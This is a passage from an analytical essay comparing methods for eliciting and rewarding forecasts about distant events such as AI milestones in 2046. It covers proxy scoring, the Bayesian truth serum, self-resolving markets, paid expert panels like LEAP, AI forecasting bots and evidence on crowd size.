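Proxy scoring rules are simpler because they don't need separate groups. The organiser combines all the forecasts, for example by taking their mean, and scores each person against the result as if it were the outcome. Witkowski and colleagues proposed this in 2017. Combined forecasts are usually more accurate than individual ones, so a forecaster who trusts the crowd more than themselves may see the mean as a reasonable substitute for the outcome. But someone who believes 60% and expects a mean of 50% does best by reporting 50%, and Lehmann notes that Witkowski's group acknowledged that honest reporting isn't always the best strategy under these rules.

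Some of the better evidence since 2024 concerns proxy scoring. Lehmann reports a 2025 experiment by Atanasov and colleagues on forecasts of unlikely events, which are hard to score because the events rarely happen. Participants under a proxy rule were significantly more accurate than people who weren't rewarded for accuracy, and about as accurate as those under Brier scoring. This matters for questions about AI catastrophes, to which most forecasters assign low probabilities, though it doesn't show how people would forecast over decades.

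Proxy scores might also help organisers find skilled forecasters sooner. In 2023, Atanasov, Karger and Tetlock used records from two past tournaments to combine ordinary scores on resolved questions with proxy scores on open ones. The combined score predicted final accuracy better than scores on resolved questions alone, especially early on, when few questions had resolved. The proxy scores predicted accuracy very well in one dataset but hardly at all in the other. The participants had been competing to predict outcomes, so the records can't show how they would have behaved if they had been rewarded only for their proxy scores. Lehmann makes this objection to any test that reuses forecasts people made under ordinary scoring.

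### The Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec introduced the Bayesian truth serum in 2004 to deal with people who hold unpopular opinions and would lose out by admitting them. Each person gives an answer and also predicts how many others will give each possible answer. The organiser then rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted:

score for an answer = ln(actual share who gave it / average predicted share)

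Suppose 30% of experts say that AI will pass some milestone by 2046, and the average prediction (a geometric mean) was that 20% would say so. Those who said yes score ln(30/20), or +0.41, and those who said no score ln(70/80), or −0.13, even though they are the majority. Everyone also receives a score for how well they predicted the share of experts giving each answer.

Honest answers can score best because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who believes the answer is yes will usually expect more yes answers than someone who believes it is no. They should therefore think the crowd is underestimating how many people will answer yes, and so expect yes to score best. This depends on everyone starting from the same assumptions, differing only in the evidence they have seen, and answering honestly. Lehmann notes that existing data often show people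 starting from very different assumptions.

The method also needs a large crowd. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), which applies the method to training language models, cites an example with three respondents in which answering honestly isn't the best strategy and taking part isn't always worthwhile. It also notes that a person who predicts a share of 0% or 100% can lose an unlimited amount.

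Lehmann's main complaint is that in most of the experiments, the researchers never explained the method and only assured participants that honest answers would earn the most. Participants did become more honest, but they might have done so under any formula. An exception is an experiment by Weaver and Prelec, in which participants saw their scores after each question but weren't told that honesty was rewarded. They had to say which names they recognised from a list that included invented ones, and they claimed to recognise fewer invented names as the experiment went on.

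One attempt to use the serum for long-term forecasts of energy prices produced scores that seem unlikely to encourage careful thought. An expert would have received a high score for predicting that the oil price in Australia would rise by 11% to 25%, or by 51% or more, but a score below zero for predicting a rise of 26% to 50%.

Choice-matching, a later variation, adds a question that will resolve soon. In Lehmann's example, participants predict what share of the world's energy will come from fusion in 2100 and whether a company will reach a fusion milestone by 2030. Part of their reward depends on their own accuracy on the 2030 question, and part on the average accuracy on that question of everyone who gave the same answer about 2100. A fusion sceptic should give the same 2100 answer as other sceptics, since they will probably give the 2030 answer that the sceptic considers most accurate.

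This gives the distant forecast an early reward that depends on a real event, but it works only if people's views on the two questions are correlated. A study in Warsaw paired how much people would pay for solar panels with how much they would pay for planting trees. Only 54% of respondents thought that people who would pay more for one would pay more for the other, and 25% thought the opposite. An organiser would have to check that views are correlated before pairing an AI milestone in 2030 with a question about 2046.

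### Markets that never use the outcome

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, try to avoid the pull towards shared opinion by letting forecasters see each other's forecasts. Traders arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and enter their own. After each forecast, the market has a small fixed probability of ending. When it ends, the last trader's forecast replaces the outcome, and everyone except the last few traders earns money for moving the market towards it.

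If a trader changes the forecast from q₀ to q and the last trader says r, the payment is

b × [r ln(q/q₀) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q)/(1 − q₀))]

This is Hanson's market maker with r in place of the outcome. Suppose b is 1,000 and the forecaster who believes 60% moves the 2046 question from 50% to 60%. If the last trader also says 60%, the forecaster makes $20, the same as their expected profit from Hanson's market in 2046. They make $61 if the last trader says 70% and lose $20 if the last trader says 50%.

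An organiser who wants about 50 traders would give the market a 2% chance of ending after each one. With one trader a week, the market would last about a year on average. The sponsor's largest possible loss on these payments is still $693, as in Hanson's market.

A trader could try to influence the forecast that decides their pay. If the trader says 70% instead of 60%, and later traders take this as honest evidence and finish at 70%, the payment rises from $20 to $82. To prevent this, the market needs enough later traders with their own information that one exaggerated report hardly affects the final forecast. The last few traders don't have enough people after them, so they receive a flat fee. Because the market ends at random, nobody knows whether they will be one of the last.

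Srinivasan and colleagues give a formula for how many later traders are enough. Suppose each trader has one private clue that points to yes or no and is right 60%, 70% or 80% of the time. The table shows how many later traders would guarantee that the forecast a trader should expect at the end is within one percentage point of their own belief:

| Clue is right | Later traders needed for the guarantee |
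|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 149 |
| 70% of the time | 45 |
| 80% of the time | 21 |

Fewer forecasters might be enough in practice, since these numbers cover the worst case. But clues about AI in 2046 are probably weak, and many of the AI questions on Metaculus have fewer than 149 forecasters. The method may therefore need more forecasters than it can get on the kind of question it is intended for, which attracts few people.

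The proof that honesty is an equilibrium makes five assumptions:

- Traders are perfectly rational and don't mind risk, and everyone knows this.
- They all start from the same beliefs about the outcome and about what clues people might have.
- Different clues lead to different forecasts, so a trader can work out what earlier traders knew from what they said.
- The clues are independent of each other once the outcome is given.
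- Every clue is at least slightly informative, and none is close to conclusive.

Srinivasan and colleagues point out that the proofs for ordinary prediction markets use nearly the same list of assumptions, and only the last one is new. However, when some of the assumptions fail, an ordinary market still pays according to what happened. In a self-resolving market, traders who have all read the same mistaken paper can carry its error through to the last forecast and be paid for it.

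The assumption about shared starting beliefs looks especially doubtful for AI. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) raises the problem of two populations of traders, each with its own shared starting beliefs. In McCaslin's study, AI experts put the chance of extinction at 17% on average and superforecasters at 0.25%. If the last trader were equally likely to come from either group, and neither group persuaded the other, everyone's most profitable forecast would be about 9%, which hardly anyone believes. The last trader also has a lot of power. The rule about the final few traders would be hard to enforce on an open website, because one person could make all the final trades from several accounts.

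If everyone repeats the current forecast, the scoring rule pays nothing because nobody has moved it. Honest traders can expect to earn more, so this market gives people less reason to settle on a lazy answer than reciprocal scoring does. But in the model, traders already have their clues, and the work of finding them is left out. Someone who would need ten hours of research to earn an expected $20 may still prefer to do nothing.

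Srinivasan and colleagues also describe a version with two separate markets, in which traders in one are scored against a trader in the other. This is close to reciprocal scoring, and it again tempts traders to lean towards the shared starting belief. It also splits the information between two prices. A sponsor could instead reserve the final places for a panel of people it trusts. Everyone else would then be predicting the panel's forecasts, as in the 2021 experiment, and the results would depend on how much the panel knew about 2046.

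### Experiments with self-resolving markets

Srinivasan and colleagues call for experiments on their design, and none seems to have appeared since. The closest evidence comes from simpler markets that pay out at their closing price. Lehmann describes a randomised trial from 2020 in which people on Prolific each saw a few draws from an urn, then used play money to trade on its share of black balls while watching a common price. The markets that settled at their own closing price were as accurate as those that settled on the true share. But very few participants passed a check that they understood the rules, so many may have thought they were in an ordinary market.

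An earlier experiment by Slamka and colleagues (2012) compared three kinds of self-resolving market with an ordinary one. The self-resolving markets did slightly worse, and on yes/no questions they were no better than chance. The experiment had only 78 participants, who may have known too little about the topics for any market to reveal much.

One real market settled this way by accident. Psychologists had been betting on whether published findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the experiments. The repeat experiments took much longer than planned, so the organisers paid out at the final market prices, and none of the traders objected. The market was right about 75% of the findings. But the traders had expected to be paid according to the results, so we can learn little from this about how they would bet if they knew from the start that the results wouldn't affect their payouts.

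*Collective intelligence in science* (2026) proposes a version in which participants trade play money and share what they know in a chat. A random draw, in which the chance of yes equals the final price, then decides the winners, and a sponsor converts their winnings into real rewards. On average this pays the same as settling at the final price, but luck plays a larger part. The paper's claim that traders can easily arrive at honest sharing rests on reasoning about data from a conventional prediction market.

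Two other lines of work since 2024 have tested bets on what other people will say. In the peer-betting experiment by Baillon, Peker and van der Zee, participants had to guess which of two boxes was the "true" one. Before answering, they could do extra unpaid tasks to draw marbles from the true box. People betting on the true answer did the most extra tasks, followed by people betting on each other's answers, then people on a fixed payment. Those who did more tasks also guessed better. This is good evidence that rewards based on other people's answers can make people work, partly because the researchers explained the payments in full. It also suggests that such rewards motivate people less than rewards based on the true answer.

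Baillon, Tereick and Wang (2025), in *Follow the money, not the majority*, developed a related market for events that never resolve. In an earlier version, which Baillon presented at a machine-learning workshop, experts say whether they endorse a statement and trade an asset whose value is the share who endorse it. If the asset costs 35 cents and 40% of the experts endorse the statement, buyers profit, so the method selects the endorsers' answer even though they are a minority. Lehmann reports that in a test of this kind of market, people were no more truthful than when the researchers simply asked them.

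Lehmann says all these methods should be compared with simply asking people, since scoring against the outcome isn't available. Simply asking often works well, and a badly designed reward can do worse. In a 2014 experiment by Gao and colleagues, participants repeatedly reported simple signals and earned money when their reports matched in certain ways. They soon learned to coordinate on false reports that paid more, while people paid a fixed amount were more honest. Telling the truth took no effort in that experiment, which favored the fixed payment. Forecasting 2046 takes a lot of effort, so the reward might help more there, but Lehmann concludes that the evidence is still too weak to recommend these methods for science, policy or business.

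### What experts think, and what they think a panel will say

Even when people answer a reciprocal question honestly, readers can easily mistake the answers for the respondents' own views of the future. This happened with a report from LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's continuing survey of AI experts and other forecasters. The survey described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of the panel would, in 2030, choose each one as the closest match to what had happened. The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, which the report originally presented as a 23% chance that this scenario would be the closest match. A footnote described the question in a third way, as the probability that panelists would choose each scenario.

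These can be very different numbers. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. They expect 85% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to choose it even if it doesn't. Under squared-error scoring, which the survey used, the best answer to the question about the panel is

0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 20% = 35%

Under a score based on absolute distance, the best answer would be 20%, because slower progress is the more likely case. *Evidence Markets* (2026) makes a similar distinction between a trader's belief about how a market will resolve and their belief about the event, which can differ when the market uses traders' own evidence to decide the result.

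Readers pointed out the mistake, and the institute corrected the report. It now says that the average expert thinks 23% of the panel will say that the state of AI most closely matches the rapid scenario. The correction doesn't show which question people thought they were answering. The scenarios filled more than three pages, and at least one participating superforecaster reported misreading the question. If many others did the same, the 23% mixes forecasts about AI with forecasts about the panel.

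The institute asked about the panel partly because researchers can score those forecasts. People may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, but the share of panelists who choose each one will be a definite number. Karger, who helped produce the report, also argued that the question is useful with stubborn people, because someone who will say "rapid" whatever happens can still honestly predict what everyone else will say. The critics acknowledged that the mistake concerned only one of the survey's 18 questions. Karger replied that several pieces of evidence supported each of the report's five main findings, and that the criticism had no large effect on the results.

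The critics suggested asking a direct question about AI progress alongside a scored one about the panel. Two people might each say that half the panel will choose "rapid", one because they think rapid progress has a 50% chance of happening and the panel will judge it correctly, and the other because they think the panel will answer at random. The direct question would show the difference, but the institute would have no agreed outcome in 2030 to score it against.

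## The view that a paid panel or AI forecasters can replace the open crowd

The Forecasting Research Institute pays LEAP's forecasters a fee for every survey they complete, so LEAP can ask them questions that nobody will be able to score in 2030. Supporters of paid panels see this as the simplest way to deal with the long wait for questions to resolve. The sponsor chooses people who are likely to forecast well, pays them for their time and collects their forecasts within weeks. A cheaper version uses AI systems instead of people.

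### Paying for work instead of results

A fee paid this month is worth the same to a forecaster whether the question resolves next year or in 2046. A fee can also cost the sponsor less. Hiring someone for ten hours of research at $50 an hour costs $500, while a sponsor who uses Hanson's market maker has to risk up to $17,329 to offer the same expected reward. The sponsor who pays a fee also learns the result of the research even if it only confirms the crowd's 50%.

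A forecaster paid a flat fee earns as much by copying the crowd as by working out their own forecast. In the 2021 experiment on reciprocal scoring, people whose only prize was awarded by lottery worked almost as long as those competing on accuracy, but their forecasts were worse. A panel therefore depends on finding people who will make an effort without being paid for accuracy. The usual candidates are experts on the subject and superforecasters, who are chosen for their record on short-term questions.

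### Four months of forecasting to 2100

The Forecasting Research Institute used a paid panel in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, including 32 AI experts. They faced 172 questions, with dates as late as 2100. When recruiting experts, the organisers asked for at least three hours a week for 12 to 16 weeks and advertised pay of $2,000 to $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy. An expert who worked the minimum hours for the lowest payment would earn $42 to $56 an hour.

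The tournament had four stages. Participants first forecast alone and wrote down their reasons. They then worked in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, and then in mixed teams. In the last stage, they read another team's arguments and could revise their forecasts again. The organisers used reciprocal scoring on questions too distant to score against outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes bonuses for people who both wrote persuasive arguments and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts.

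At the end, the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group changed the other's forecasts much, despite the rewards for good arguments.

They suggest that forecasters look for evidence that supports their existing view when the outcome is unlikely to embarrass them. This fits their finding that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. If they are right, a fee can keep people forecasting but can't replace the prospect of being proved wrong. The pattern could also arise without this bias, because someone who expects the danger to come from systems that nobody will build before 2040 should give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones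 for 2100.

### Dropouts and fading effort

A commenter on the institute's announcement pointed out that 19% of the superforecasters and 51% of the experts dropped out. The two groups started at similar sizes, but if those rates apply to the original 169 participants, superforecasters ended up outnumbering experts almost two to one, about 72 to 39.

The commenter's explanation was that superforecasters already see a long tournament as a normal use of their spare time, while most experts would find it strange to agree to one. The experts who do agree may be unusual in other ways. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which concern about AI risk is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts' 6% may therefore be a poor guide to what AI researchers in general would say.

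Some who stayed put in less effort over time. One participant described "losing more and more intrinsic motivation" because everything took longer than expected. A single initial forecast about a pandemic took about 90 minutes, half the weekly minimum. Comments from teammates usually took more than a week to arrive, by which time the participant had forgotten the details. The team had a dozen members, most of them anonymous, and the participant thought groups of three to five would have been more engaging. Another participant found the tournament "a drag at points" but kept going out of commitment, belief in the project and the promise of money.

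A third participant said that superforecasters and experts began talking to each other only after months of work, when the organisers no longer required forum posts. Tiredness may therefore have contributed to the failure to agree, although this participant thought other causes mattered more.

The participants lost interest within months because the work was long and the replies were slow. None of these complaints is about having to wait until 2100. An organiser can shorten the work and speed up the replies more easily than change the date of the event.

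The forecasts also stopped when the tournament did. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, participants made their last updates on October 31, 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT a month later. A sponsor who wants skilled people's views on 2100 after each big development in AI would have to keep paying them.

### Why predicting colleagues is not the same as being right

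The institute also found that the participants who best predicted others' views gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. This might look like evidence that the risks are low, since organisers use reciprocal scoring to find good forecasters.

People often assume that others think much as they do. Suppose the group's median forecast is 2%. One forecaster believes 1% and guesses that the median is 1.5%, while another believes 10% and guesses 6%. The first predicts the median more accurately, whether the true risk is 1% or 10%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues found that strong believers in AI risk made this kind of mistake, overestimating other people's long-range forecasts of that risk.

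The result also depends on whom the organisers invited. If most of the panel had been worried experts, the people with high estimates might have been the better predictors. The accuracy results so far don't settle the matter either. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

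### A monthly panel

LEAP began in June 2025, and the institute plans to run it for three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes it as in many ways a follow-up to the tournament. Each monthly survey has five or six questions. Panelists explain their reasons but forecast alone, so they don't have to wait for teammates.

| Group | People in the first three surveys | Pay per survey | Median minutes spent | Pay per hour at that pace |
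|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 339 | $166.67 | 44 | $227 |
| Superforecasters | 60 | $83.33 | 90 | $56 |
| Public | 1,400 | $8 | 29 | $17 |

The real hourly rates are probably lower, because the timer stops when someone leaves the page to look something up. The superforecasters still spent twice as long as the experts and were paid half as much. They also wrote more, with 47% of their explanations longer than 100 words, compared with 25% of the experts'.

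Experts were hard to recruit even when offered money. Of the roughly 4,000 experts on the institute's list, 280 (7%) completed at least one survey. Among people in the AI industry, the rate was 3.5%. (The panel's total of 339 includes others, such as people whom invited experts recommended.) By contrast, 60 of the 67 superforecasters the institute invited took part.

The people who answered also differed from those invited. About 28% had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of invitees, and 8% worked at leading AI companies, compared with 18%. Murphy and colleagues gave more weight to underrepresented groups to correct for this, and the results barely changed. But weighting can't correct for unmeasured differences, such as how interesting people find questions about the future of AI.

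Murphy and colleagues say that expert completions fell by 23% between the first and second surveys and by 4% between the second and third. The 23% figure can't be right for experts alone. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that 277 experts answered the second survey, so a 23% drop would mean that about 360 answered the first, but only 339 completed any of the three. Both percentages fit the whole panel, including the public, much better. Expert completions probably fell by no more than 18% between the first two surveys.

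Few people seem to have taken the fee and done nothing for it. The institute excluded two experts and 35 members of the public for low effort. Its test was lenient, though, since it excluded only people who averaged both under 15 minutes per survey and under ten words per explanation.

LEAP rewards accuracy as well as participation, with prizes awarded under proper scoring rules when questions resolve. It also awards prizes for the best explanations. If an outcome can't be measured directly, the institute plans to ask the panel for its best estimate on the resolution date. This works while the panel exists, but for a question about 2050, someone would have to reassemble the panel or trust a later one.

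### Asking the same people again

In the spring of 2026, LEAP repeated a question for the first time. It asked forecasters how important AI will be by 2040 on a scale devised by the writer Nate Silver, with credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and the rise of humans at 10. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times, about nine months apart. That is at least two-thirds of those who answered the first survey, a much higher share than the tournament retained among its experts.

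| Group | Average expected level, 2025 | Average expected level, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

These averages cover the same people each time, so the rise can't come from new members with different opinions, as it could on an open platform. Individual answers moved much more than the averages. 74% of participants stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, 15% rose by more than one level, and 11% fell by more than one. Some of those who made the larger changes presumably had good reasons, but others may have forgotten their first answer and started again, which would make part of the movement noise. The institute could estimate that noise by repeating a question after a week in which little happened.

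LEAP plans to repeat its recurring questions only once a year, so it can't replace a crowd that reacts to news every day. But it would be fairly cheap to have thirty superforecasters answer the 2046 question once a year. At LEAP's rates, this would cost about $400 to $500 annually, or $8,000 to $10,000 by 2046, plus prizes and staff. Kalshi's minimum liquidity reward would cost about $7,300 over the same period and would not guarantee any research.

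A panel can also get answers to questions that open crowds mostly ignore. Only 76 people on Metaculus had forecast whether AI would nearly wipe out humanity before 2100. LEAP's ninth survey, which took about three weeks, included a question about an AI-related catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's population. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert put the chance by 2100 at 10% if AI progress is rapid before 2030 and 2% if it is slow.

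The choice of forecasters may change the answer a lot. The median LEAP expert expects artificial general intelligence by 2050, while the Metaculus crowd's median is April 2030. Much of the gap could come from the definitions. LEAP's requires an AI system to beat 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost, and more than half the panel must agree that such a system exists. Even so, a government that paid for the panel and ignored the crowd would get a very different impression of how soon to prepare.

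LEAP's experts have also underestimated AI progress on some measurable questions. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that this was five problems out of 15, and that earlier models had already solved three between them. The experts missed by more on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. The median expert predicted 75% by the end of 2030, but Benjamin Todd (2026) reports in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that models had reached 94% by September 2026.

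### Fees with a threshold

The Social Science Prediction Platform, where researchers collect forecasts of their studies' results, pays its panelists on stricter terms. According to its *About the Forecasting Panel*, panelists receive $200 for six months if they complete at least 80% of the surveys, usually for 15 to 25 projects. They can earn another $200 in the next six months, and those in the more accurate half then get a $300 bonus.

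With 20 projects, a panelist who completes 16 earns $12.50 for each, far less than LEAP pays its experts, and a panelist who completes 15 earns nothing. The threshold gives people a strong reason to finish the last few surveys, but it also gives anyone who has missed five a reason to give up until the next period. LEAP pays for each survey separately, so a panelist who misses one can still earn money by completing the next.

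The platform started its first panel in 2023 and was recruiting for a third in the summer of 2026 (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2026, *Apply to join the SSPP Forecasting Panel!*). That suggests the panel works well enough to repeat, although the number of panelists who reach 80% would be better evidence. Its accuracy bonus is harder to copy because it depends on results that arrive within a year. An organiser asking about 2046 would have to base the bonus on other questions that resolve sooner.

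Paying more may not be the best way to keep people on a panel. *Intervals, Incentives, and Individual Habits*, a study of online surveys that invite the same people back, found that the payment rate had no significant effect on how many returned. It suggests that shorter gaps between sessions may help more than small pay rises. The participants were users of paid survey websites, so the result may not apply to professors. If it does, an organiser should ask about 2046 in one survey a year and give the panel other questions in between, rather than convene it only once a year.

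### AI forecasters

An AI system can forecast without the recruitment and reminders that a survey panel needs. Suppose each forecast costs $1 in computing. Updating the 2046 question every month for twenty years would cost $240, while a person would need about 40 hours to do the same. Updating a thousand such questions would cost $1,000 a month. Karger, Bastani and colleagues, who created ForecastBench, a standard test for comparing AI and human forecasters, list this ability to forecast "at scale" among AI's attractions.

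Organisers already use AI forecasters to answer more questions than people can. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, published forecasts from several AI systems alongside its expert survey. Its *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) has expert forecasts for six main events, but the AI systems also answered questions that the experts never saw.

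On short-term questions, the best AI systems are now about as accurate as the best people. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Ben Wilson (2026) compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on Metaculus questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which was a statistical tie. On Metaculus' usual log scale, that is roughly the difference between giving 60.2% and 60% to something that then happens. In spring 2025, the gap was about 20 points, which is like the difference between giving 73% and 60%. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines. No AI had won it before, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026).

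These contests covered a few months at most, so they don't show how well AI systems forecast events in 2046. Developers also can't simply test today's models on twenty-year questions from 2006, because the models' training data include the outcomes. They could use older models whose training data end before the events, but those models are weaker and could be tested only over a few years.

### Whether a thousand copies know more than one

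Combining forecasts works best when people make different mistakes. Copies of one AI model have read the same material and are likely to share many mistakes. If n forecasts are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of ρ, averaging them is as good as averaging this many independent forecasts:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

| Correlation between errors | 10 forecasts are worth | 1,000 forecasts are worth |
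|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

When copies of an AI forecaster have a correlation of 0.8, running a thousand instead of ten barely improves the forecast. A crowd of bots could therefore be far larger than the 1,900 people on the AGI question and still contain much less information.

Some repetition helps, since a model can give different answers to the same question. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that 86% of the winning bots in Metaculus' autumn 2025 contest combined several forecasts. Bots that searched for information through more services also tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.42, although no single service gave a significant advantage. This may mean that different sources of evidence matter more than extra copies of the same model, or that people who build good bots tend to pay for more services.

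People on a panel share mistakes too. LEAP gives all its panelists the same background information, and Murphy and colleagues warn that this makes their forecasts less independent. But people and AI systems probably share fewer mistakes with each other than copies of a model do. If an AI forecast and an equally accurate human forecast have errors that correlate at 0.3, averaging the two reduces the variance of the error by 35%, while averaging a thousand copies of a model whose errors correlate at 0.8 reduces it by only 20%.

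Good Judgment, the company that sells superforecasters' predictions, argues in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* for combining superforecasters and AI. It has a commercial interest in doing so, but the arithmetic supports the combination as long as the people remain about as accurate as the machines. A comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* criticizes ForecastBench's main comparison for setting one model's forecast against the median of a crowd of superforecasters, which gave the humans the benefit of averaging.

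AI forecasters may also draw on the open crowd, since a bot that reads Metaculus or Polymarket before answering can use what people there have found out. If those people leave because bots seem to have replaced them, the bots will increasingly read each other's forecasts.

### What a reward does for an AI system

A twenty-year wait for payment doesn't discourage an AI system, because it isn't giving up interest on savings. Prize money goes to the developer, who is as reluctant to wait as any other investor. For the model, a reward is a signal that changes its behavior during training, and a question that resolves in 2046 can't provide that signal until then. Developers have to train on questions that resolve soon, or on substitutes such as Arun's chain of later forecasts, and hope the skill carries over to long-range questions.

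An AI system also won't stay the same until 2046. Developers replace their models every few months, so the system forecasting in 2030 will not be the one the sponsor chose for its record. If the forecast rises from 50% to 60% after an upgrade, readers can't tell whether the world changed or only the model. An organiser can check by giving the old and new models the same evidence and comparing their answers, if the developer still offers the old one.

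## Whether participation, rewards and short-range skill improve forecasts decades ahead

Sponsors of human forecasters, like developers of AI ones, hope that skill on short-range questions will carry over to questions that resolve in 2046. Most of the proposed remedies also depend on assumptions about accuracy. Paying interest or subsidising liquidity improves forecasts only if larger crowds are more accurate, and prizes and scoring schemes help only if they make people more accurate as well as more active. Almost all the evidence on these points comes from questions that resolved within a few years.

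### Where a larger crowd stops helping

Larger crowds have done somewhat better on Metaculus. The table covers several hundred yes/no questions that resolved within a year. It gives the average Brier score of the Community Prediction a quarter of the way through each question's life. Always answering 50% would score 0.25.

| Forecasters by then | All questions | Only where the crowd said 10% to 90% |
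|---|---|---|
| 2–15 | 0.189 | 0.209 |
| 16–31 | 0.183 | 0.192 |
| 32–90 | 0.170 | 0.186 |
| 91–181 | 0.137 | 0.149 |

On average, the score improved by 0.012 each time the crowd doubled, but the margin of error just included no improvement. Popular questions also tend to be easier, because many of them have a nearly certain answer. The right-hand column excludes questions with nearly certain answers, and the pattern is much the same.

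A fairer test is to follow the same questions as their crowds grow. On 163 questions that ended up with 32 to 90 forecasters, the Brier score fell from 0.236 with two people to 0.197 with eight and 0.179 with 32, so about two-thirds of the improvement came by the eighth person. These figures probably still overstate the benefit of large crowds, because later forecasters had read more recent news.

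There is little sign that later forecasters just copied the crowd. The gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles of forecasts stayed at about 20 percentage points as crowds grew from two people to 32, whereas copying would have narrowed it.

The gains tail off because people share some mistakes, as copies of an AI model do. Suppose everyone forecasting the 2046 question has read the same papers and so shares an error of 10 percentage points, while each person's own mistakes scatter their forecast by another 20. With n forecasters, the expected squared error of the average is

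0.10² + 0.20²/n

That is 0.050 for one person, 0.014 for ten and 0.0104 for a hundred. With 1,900 people, as on the AGI question, it is 0.0100, and adding another thousand would barely lower it.

The Metaculus figures don't cover questions that run for decades. The best evidence on those comes from *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), in which Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about events up to 25 years away. They drew random groups of different sizes from their forecasters and averaged each group's answers. As the groups got larger, accuracy again rose quickly and then levelled off, and averaging helped most at 25 years. A more elaborate method, designed to pick out what each person knows that others don't, did better than a plain average at 5 and 10 years but slightly worse at 25. Tetlock and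 colleagues suggest that disagreement about the distant future may be mostly noise.

If so, a distant question needs only a moderate number of forecasters. Several of the AI and economic questions on Metaculus have five to eight, and adding ten more to each would probably help more than doubling the number on the AGI question.

Metaculus could use forecasts it already holds to check whether having more forecasters improves accuracy over horizons of a few years. For questions that ran for at least five years, it could draw random groups of 5, 10, 30 and 100 from the people who had active forecasts on the same early date, so that everyone had access to the same news, and compare the groups' scores. This wouldn't show whether newcomers attracted by a reward forecast as well as people who came without one. To test that, Metaculus would have to promote a random half of its new long-running questions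 and wait for them to resolve.

### Accuracy or activity

Real-money markets don't always forecast more accurately than play-money ones. In *Prediction Markets: Does Money Matter?*, Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues (2004) compared two exchanges on 208 American football games and found the play-money exchange about as accurate as the real-money one. Rosenbloom and Notz (2006) used the same two exchanges and found real money significantly more accurate on subjects other than sport. But a bet on a football game ties up money only for days. On distant questions, real money has the further disadvantage that Page and Clemen describe, so any advantage it has on short questions might shrink or disappear.

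Prizes seem to improve accuracy when questions resolve soon, as they did in the 2021 experiment on reciprocal scoring. Over longer periods, there is stronger evidence that rewards increase participation than that they improve accuracy. In Maresca's simulated markets, paying interest had a large effect on participation but a small effect on average error.

Forecasters competing for cash prizes still made systematic mistakes about AI. An analysis on the website of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, examined a Metaculus tournament on AI progress because its cash prizes would presumably lead to more careful forecasts. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power, research output and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. Nobody ran the same questions without prizes, so the prizes may still have reduced the errors.

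A recent example from Kalshi, which pays both real money and interest, isn't encouraging. The exchange has a market on when someone will settle P versus NP, the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that the price of a solution before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50% within about a week, after an AI system helped prove a different famous conjecture. Mowshowitz thinks 5% was too low and the jump was an overreaction. He also thinks the prices for 2029, 2030 and 2035 are too low to be consistent with the 2028 price. P versus NP is still unsolved, so nobody can score these prices yet.

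The forecasters in Tetlock's study had very little to gain. They answered anonymously, spent about a minute on each country, and made 25-year forecasts in 1997 that couldn't be scored until 2022. They still did better than simple rules. We can't tell how much better they would have done with a reward, but they evidently didn't need the prospect of one to achieve some accuracy.

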